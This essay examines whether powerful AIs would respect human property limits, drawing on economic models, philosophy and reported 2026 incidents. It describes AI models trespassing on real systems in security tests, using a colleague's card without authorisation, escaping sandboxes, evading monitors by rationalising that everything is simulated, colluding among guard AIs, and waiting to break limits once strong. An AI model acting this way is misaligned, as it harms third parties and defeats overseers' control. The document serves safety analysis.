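Guive Assadi's argument works even if people have no useful work left. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other forty-nine American states don't take everything in Alaska, worth roughly \$1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because other property owners would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property stop investing and working. Assadi told AXRP that when the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's factories and land after 1917, industrial output fell by 80%.

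AIs that own shares, land and bonds would have the same reason to leave human property alone. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that the AIs could draw an obvious line, keeping property rights for everyone who does something useful and denying them to humans, who don't. Assadi answered that AIs that are useful now will become obsolete. If the weakest working AIs helped to establish that the useless may be robbed, they would be robbed too when better models replaced them. Assadi asked anyone who thinks constant upgrades would save AIs from this why humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan replied that AIs may well be easier to upgrade than people.

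*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the opposite answer. It argues that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours, just as a farmer can take his hen's eggs without anyone concluding that he will rob his neighbours next. AIs might also have better ways to trust each other than watching how each treats humans, such as inspecting each other's minds. The supplement describes an imaginary city whose laws give most of the property, and all the big decisions, to mice. It predicts that the mice wouldn't stay in charge for long, though not how the humans living there would take over.

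Unlike the hen, who never held title to the eggs, people are already named in the land registers and share ledgers that AIs would use, and removing them would disrupt many contracts. Assadi's argument relies on this. Amazon is far more sophisticated than an ice-cream seller on a beach, but it doesn't rob him, because both belong to one legal system. The clearest case Assadi knows of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out is the British settlement of Tasmania, where two societies met suddenly and shared no law. He concludes that the argument depends on AIs joining the economy gradually. It fails if one AI improves itself so fast that it has no rivals to worry about. In early 2026, he put the chance of this at 5–10%. Anyone who thinks it more likely should put less weight on property rights.

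Some historical cases also count against him. Under the old English law of marriage, a wife's money and goods became her husband's, and slave societies denied all property to a large part of the population. Lenders and merchants in those places still trusted one another. A society can exclude a whole category of people from ownership without its other owners panicking, provided the category is clear enough that they are sure they are outside it, and "human" is a very clear category.

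Other AIs' fear of being next may do more to restrain a benevolent optimiser than a thief. An AI that takes villagers' fields because it could farm them better shows that it acts on a principle that would equally justify taking a slower AI's data centre. Other AIs would therefore have good reason to stop it early.

### A ruler that leaves something behind

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks how much a selfish superintelligence would take if it could take anything. His AI wants zinc that humans own and gives no weight to their welfare. It buys the zinc as long as a government can punish theft for less than the loss the theft causes. Someone drafting the limit would still have to worry about small trespasses, because nobody has a reason to punish one that costs less than the court case.

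Thompson then makes the humans weaker. If no government can punish the AI but people can move to the territory of a rival AI, it takes only part of their zinc, so that they stay. If they can't leave, it still does best to take a part, because people who lose everything stop producing. Let $S$ be what it gets by taking everything today, $s$ the smaller amount it can take in each later period once people have given up, $T$ the amount it can take every period without discouraging them, and $\delta$ the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. It taxes people instead of stripping them when

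$$\delta\,(S - s) \ge S - T$$

With the invented values $S = 100$, $T = 40$ and $s = 10$, this requires $\delta$ to be at least two thirds. An AI that expects to exist for centuries would probably meet that requirement easily.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. A patient AI will then pay them in advance to produce more. So the worst outcome happens only when nobody can punish the AI, nobody can leave, and the AI is impatient.

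This argument is comforting about survival but not about property, since an AI that takes 40 units of zinc from people every year forever isn't keeping to a property limit. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also covers slavery, with the AI as a "rational slave-owner" that feeds and educates its workers because they produce more that way. The argument also requires people to produce something the AI wants. If the AI's robots could mine the zinc more cheaply and the miners were in the way, a patient AI would have no reason to leave the miners anything.

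### Waiting, and looking for ways across

All these incentives can change even if the AI doesn't. An AI that trades because it might lose a fight loses that reason once it is sure to win, and Salib and Goldstein deliberately exclude from their model AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. Patience makes Thompson's AI a moderate ruler, but it would also help the AI wait until it could safely break the limit. Human con artists tend to be impulsive, but an AI might behave perfectly for thirty years if it expected to be strong enough after that.

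Moving the legal limit doesn't remove the problem that some AIs would gain by breaking it. In an online debate about AI rights, one participant compared giving AIs property so that they needn't deceive us to giving burglars money so that they needn't pick locks. An AI that wants property will look for a way round a ban on owning it, and an AI that may own property but would profit from releasing a dangerous virus will look for a way to release it unseen. The opposing participant replied that a well-placed limit leaves most AIs with little to gain by breaking it, since even a paperclip maximiser can buy paperclips. This seems right about small gains and weak AIs, but it doesn't cover an AI that could get many more paperclips by trading honestly most of the time and cheating now and then.

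Suppose that crossing the line gains the AI $G$ if nobody notices and costs it $L$ if somebody does, and that the chance of being noticed is $p$. Crossing pays when

$$(1 - p)\,G > p\,L$$

To deter the AI, the penalty has to be at least 1.5 times the gain if $p$ is 40%, and at least 99 times if $p$ is 1%.

A benevolent AI is hard to deter with penalties. What it wants most may lie outside its property, such as a village where nobody smokes, and it can't buy that as a paperclip maximiser buys paperclips. If it pays a fine to the village, its score $U(w)$ may barely fall, because the village can use the money to repair the school. The threat of confiscation should work better, because the AI would lose its farm and its chance to do good later. But that threat also gives it a reason to hide a trespass, so that it can go on helping people.

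Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that threats can control an AI only while it wants to survive and its designers have more knowledge and physical power than it does. She thinks the designers' advantage can't last, and proposes a social contract that benefits both sides. Salib and Goldstein's difficulty with large promises applies here too, because a party strong enough to ignore the contract needs some reason beyond the contract itself to keep to it.

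### An AI that wants to respect the limit

An AI that valued the limit would keep to it even when crossing it was safe and profitable. Some people doubt that anyone could build such an AI, because they expect any AI powerful enough to invent new technology and improve itself to be a pure consequentialist, one that cares only about the state of the world in the distant future. A pure consequentialist would follow a rule only as long as the rule was useful.

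Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on Carlsmith's essay defending niceness. He thinks an AI could care enough about results to be very capable and also have lasting preferences about following norms, as humans can. An engineer can badly want to finish a bridge and still not want to steal steel for it.

The AI must still prefer to keep to the limit after reflecting on that preference. Suppose a developer trains an AI to maximise a score, $U(w)$, and separately bars it from trespassing. The AI would score higher without the bar, so it has a reason to remove the bar or to build a second AI without one. An AI that also cared about how it acted, and about what the machines it built did on its behalf, would see removing the bar as a loss.

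Even a selfish AI may hesitate to build something stronger than itself. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models a paperclip-making AI that can gain power only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. He concludes that the first AI would refuse to do so, because the specialist would take its resources. But the result does not hold if the first AI can gain power by itself, or can give the specialist exactly the goals it wants.

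Byrnes was less confident that norm-respecting AIs would last. He argued that, other things being equal, the future will look more like what a purely consequentialist AI wants than what a norm-respecting one wants, because the consequentialist can do everything its rival can and also seize power ruthlessly when nobody is looking. It can even keep up a reputation for decency while that is useful. An AI can also run more copies of itself instead of having to win allies through generosity or charm, as humans do. He had no firm view on how decisive this would be.

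He also warned that boundaries might be easy to defend only while our technology is immature. Tiny robots that ignore boundaries may be much easier to build than tiny robots that respect them, or than defences against either kind. In the village, the well-behaved AI would keep its tractors behind its own fence while a less scrupulous one took over the valley. A drafter could let the limited AI help defend other people's property at their request, but it would still start with fewer options than its rival. The warning is therefore mainly an argument for limiting all powerful AIs rather than only the benevolent ones.

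The most developed proposal for building a limit into an AI's design uses the law in general as the limit. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would have AI agents designed to obey the laws that bind humans. The agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons, a status that *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares to that of certain Spanish entities that lack legal personality. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that before governments give an agent any public power, they should check that it will obey the law even when someone orders it not to.

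Salib and Goldstein argue that duties can't deter an AI that has no rights. This matters less if the AI obeys because it wants to. A law-following AI would stay out of the villagers' fields, the clinic's records and the tractors' software even without a separate property limit. But the law has gaps, and the AI might dig forty wells beside the river because no statute mentioned wells. As AIs start to help write and interpret the law, following it will also restrain them less. The drafter would therefore want the AI to value the limit's purpose and to leave changing the law to people.

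No one can yet reliably determine an AI's values by inspecting it, so anyone who drafts the limit and relies on those values is relying on how the AI behaves in tests.

### A master who never gives an order

Suppose the training works perfectly, and the AI could take over the village but never will. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that the villagers would still not be free. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if the person never uses it. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only for as long as the owner likes. People who depend on a powerful party's goodwill in this way watch its mood, try to please it, and can't deal with it as equals.

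Sparrow considers an AI whose makers can guarantee that it will never want to harm us. He argues that it still could if it wanted to, so we would remain subject to its will. For us to be free, the AI would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence, and adds that making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop the research.

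A property limit that the AI keeps by choice doesn't resolve this objection. The limit is valuable to the villagers, since a neighbour who never interferes is much better than one who interferes daily for their own good. But they own their fields only in the way a dog owns its basket, and they could do nothing if the AI changed its mind about the limit.

Taken literally, though, Sparrow's standard rules out many arrangements that people don't usually regard as slavery. The other forty-nine states could strip Alaskans of everything they own. Alaskans are still reasonably free, because so many people would have to agree, and courts, voters and officials could object at each step. Pettit himself allows for this kind of power. In his view, a state's laws don't dominate its citizens if they can contest those laws effectively and, as Sparrow says, overthrow the government as a last resort. So it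 matters most whether anyone else can hold the AI to the limit, which depends on how power is spread as well as on the AI's goals.

The computer scientist Mark Miller has spent much of his career on this approach. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Allison Duettmann, Miller and Christine Peterson argue for a world of many humans and AIs that cooperate voluntarily and keep one another in check, with no single agent in charge. Part of the plan is secure software built on object capabilities, where a program can act on something only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, like a key that nobody can copy. The AI couldn't reprogram the villagers' tractors overnight, however much good it expected to do, unless somebody with access had given it the key. The software limits the AI's means even if nobody knows what the AI values, but it doesn't stop the AI from talking a villager into handing over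 her key.

Yudkowsky's Sysop would also make trespass physically impossible, probably more thoroughly. But it would be the master that Sparrow describes, and nobody could contest its decisions. Many separate guards would dominate people less, because each has to fear the others, but they are more likely to fail, especially if attack is easier than defence.

The guards may also fail together. If they all run copies of the same model, they could share a goal and have little reason to report one another. Different models could strike a deal that leaves people out. When Byrnes wondered how one AI could prove to another that it had revealed its real code, Carl Shulman replied that the two could build a third AI together, in full view of each other, and gradually transfer their resources to it. According to Wei Dai, the idea came from Tim Freeman, who also proposed the respect ratio. The villagers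 couldn't check the third AI's design themselves, so they would need their own AI, from a different maker, to take part in the negotiations.

Even that AI would protect the villagers only if they could tell when to dismiss it. One participant in an online debate expected people to choose such advisers by their records, as they choose lawyers. Another asked how anyone would choose between two advisers that agreed about everything a human could check in the next three months but disagreed about the next five years. Even without an answer, the villagers can keep some protection by keeping control of things that no adviser can operate for them, such as a hand-worked valve on the river and a switch on the farm's power line. These help only while the AI still needs the river and the power line.

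## Checking whether today's AI systems stay within what they are given

Nobody can yet test whether an AI that could take over the village would leave it alone, but developers can run a simpler test of whether their current systems use only the accounts, files and machines they are authorised to use. Existing systems own nothing, so this limit on means applies to what they legitimately control. In several cases from 2026, AI systems broke the limit without rejecting it, because they had concluded that the things they were using weren't real or that they were allowed to use them.

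### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. It revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 so that models could use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec includes some limits on goals, means and effects, though OpenAI doesn't sort its rules into those categories.

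The limit on goals is the most relevant to a benevolent AI. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's models should not pursue benefiting humanity as an autonomous goal. A model may help a villager with her loans if she asks, but it shouldn't set out to fix the village's finances. This is a little different from caring only about the farm, since the model can work on anything that somebody asks it to do.

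The October text adds a reason. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and quotes a warning that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what that person "really" wants. The model may point out that a user will probably regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". This is close to a ban on presuming consent, at least the consent of the person the model works for.

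Mowshowitz notes a new rule that a model shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. Under this rule, an AI that isn't allowed to open the clinic's records shouldn't hire another agent to copy them.

The Spec now includes the rule that "GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its models.) Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects, because direct effects matter at least as much.

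The rule on controlling side effects also became weaker. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the damage from a model's mistakes. Controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly switch it off. This makes sense when only the user's own files are at risk, but side effects often fall on other people, and she can't consent for them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's firm safety boundaries still apply, and models are still expected to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The change may therefore matter less than it appears to.

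The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which one of the company's Claude models got into a real organisation's computer systems during a test. The company later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In September, it published an assessment of what the models had been doing.

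One outside partner had built all the tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could search, so it had no clear property limit to follow.

Any of this would mislead a human contractor too, and in July Anthropic treated the cases as closer to operational failures. By September it thought the models were also at fault. The three it studied closely went wrong in different ways.

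Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed it was allowed to attack because the company was reachable from the exercise and shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was using a complete copy, although most of its evidence suggested the internet was real. When it realised its mistake, it stopped the attack immediately. In most of the reruns it carried on, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped in the original run only by luck.

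The most worrying model was Claude Mythos 5, which put a malicious package on a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then got into a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Several times, when it saw signs that they were real, it noted that its next step would work either way. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

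The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the model could interpret the outputs well enough, but something about being in the middle of the task seems to have distorted its judgment.

Anthropic names two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. It also withdrew its earlier claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. That claim had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

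A property limit such as "don't use what isn't yours" applies only to things the AI recognises as somebody else's. An AI can accept the rule completely and still take people's property if it has decided that the situation is staged and the property isn't real. Clearer labels might have helped the agents in BARC-Bench, which often failed to notice a limit, but they would do less for Mythos 5, which noticed the signs and explained them away.

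A smaller case from Mythos 5's training involved something closer to ordinary property. The model had to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without clear authorisation might be financial misuse, but used it anyway because it correctly believed it was in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs safely. However, an AI that ignores ownership in simulations will also ignore it whenever it mistakes the real world for a simulation.

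### What happened when Anthropic tried again

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations and tested eight of its models in them. In the first test, the hidden data lay outside the stated scope of a security exercise, so the model couldn't succeed honestly. An automated auditor ran the scenario, and the researchers counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. The second test gave the models ordinary software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

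| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models here, did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But both did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the security exercise, so progress was uneven. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but according to Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

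Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. A good result at one kind of boundary is therefore rather weak evidence about another, and a drafter shouldn't accept a single score for "respects property". The first test also suggests that stating the boundary isn't enough, since Mythos 5 usually ignored the stated scope.

In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had concluded that something was fake. Mythos 5 usually dismissed the whole environment, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the computers were real and decided that the people were bots or actors. Write $F$ for the event that the model judges some part of its surroundings to be fake, and $H$ for a severely harmful act. Because $H$ never happened without $F$,

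$$P(H) = P(F) \times P(H \mid F).$$

For example, if a model judges something to be fake in 60% of runs and acts harmfully in half of those, the harmful rate is 30%. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and they did less harm when they reached that conclusion.

Lowering the second factor is the more reassuring improvement because it helps both in the test and in the real world. OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real is aimed at that factor. Because the test is a simulation, a model that instead got better at telling simulations from reality would judge the test fake more often. It might then score worse in the test while being safer in the real world.

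### How far to trust the numbers

The percentages come from tests in which the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these models probably trespass less often in ordinary use. Nobody can say how much less often, since Anthropic doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permission.

Even if a model never crosses the line in 150 test runs, its true rate could be as high as about 2%, because a model with a 2% rate would still have about a 5% chance of scoring zero ($0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$). At that rate, an agent that faced a thousand such temptations a day would cross the line about 20 times daily. This estimate assumes that the test resembles the real temptations.

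People usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, and so look safer than it is. In Anthropic's security exercise, suspicion was associated with worse behaviour, so the test could make a model look more dangerous than it is. Both effects may be present in the same results, and it is hard to correct for either without knowing which is larger.

A separate British case avoids part of this problem because the model was deliberately given real internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (about 21%). According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute investigated after its security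 team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in follow-up work, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested. The difference matters to a drafter because only better training would protect the village when nobody is watching. More tests of the same kind won't settle the question if the models can recognise those too.

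### Judging the act instead of the explanation

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors, separate AI systems that look for bad behaviour, would have caught the original incidents. One monitor that read the models' reasoning along with their actions flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

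Inspectors of the AI's farm should therefore compare what the AI did with the land register before reading its explanation. They shouldn't ignore the explanation, though, since the same monitor caught the research model mainly because that model had written down the harm it was doing.

Another safeguard checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look dangerous. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Blocking works much better against agents that stop when blocked. In reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after being blocked, whereas Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

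Training can also help, though it may have drawbacks. Anthropic built practice tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. An AI limited to its own property would need this skill, because some good things can't be done without somebody else's land. Anthropic left these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable.

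Anthropic now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of such tasks. The model's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1. This is fairly good evidence that developers can teach a model to stop at a boundary. It also shows how easily a company can sacrifice that behavior when users prefer a model that doesn't give up.

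### Crossing the line to help somebody

None of these tests examines whether an AI would cross a boundary to do good. The models entered other people's systems to finish an exercise, and nobody outside the exercise stood to benefit. Their behavior may not predict what they would do if crossing a boundary could save a stranger's harvest.

A benevolent AI could still reason in the same biased way. If it badly wants to help, it could convince itself that the owner would surely agree, or that the smoker's next cigarette is an emergency. Having the right principles may not prevent this. Anthropic notes that Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, then found reasons to take part in it during a business test.

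A tester could check this directly by giving an agent a farm to manage and, seemingly by accident, a working password for the neighbour's irrigation system. The agent could easily finish its own job, but it would notice that the neighbour's pump was about to fail and ruin her crop. She would be reachable by message in only some of the runs. The tester would record whether the agent warned her, asked for permission or logged in without asking. Comparing these runs with others in which the password would save the agent's own crop would show whether good intentions make trespass more likely.

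The neighbour would have to seem real, because an agent that thought she was a bot might see no harm in logging in, or no reason to help her.
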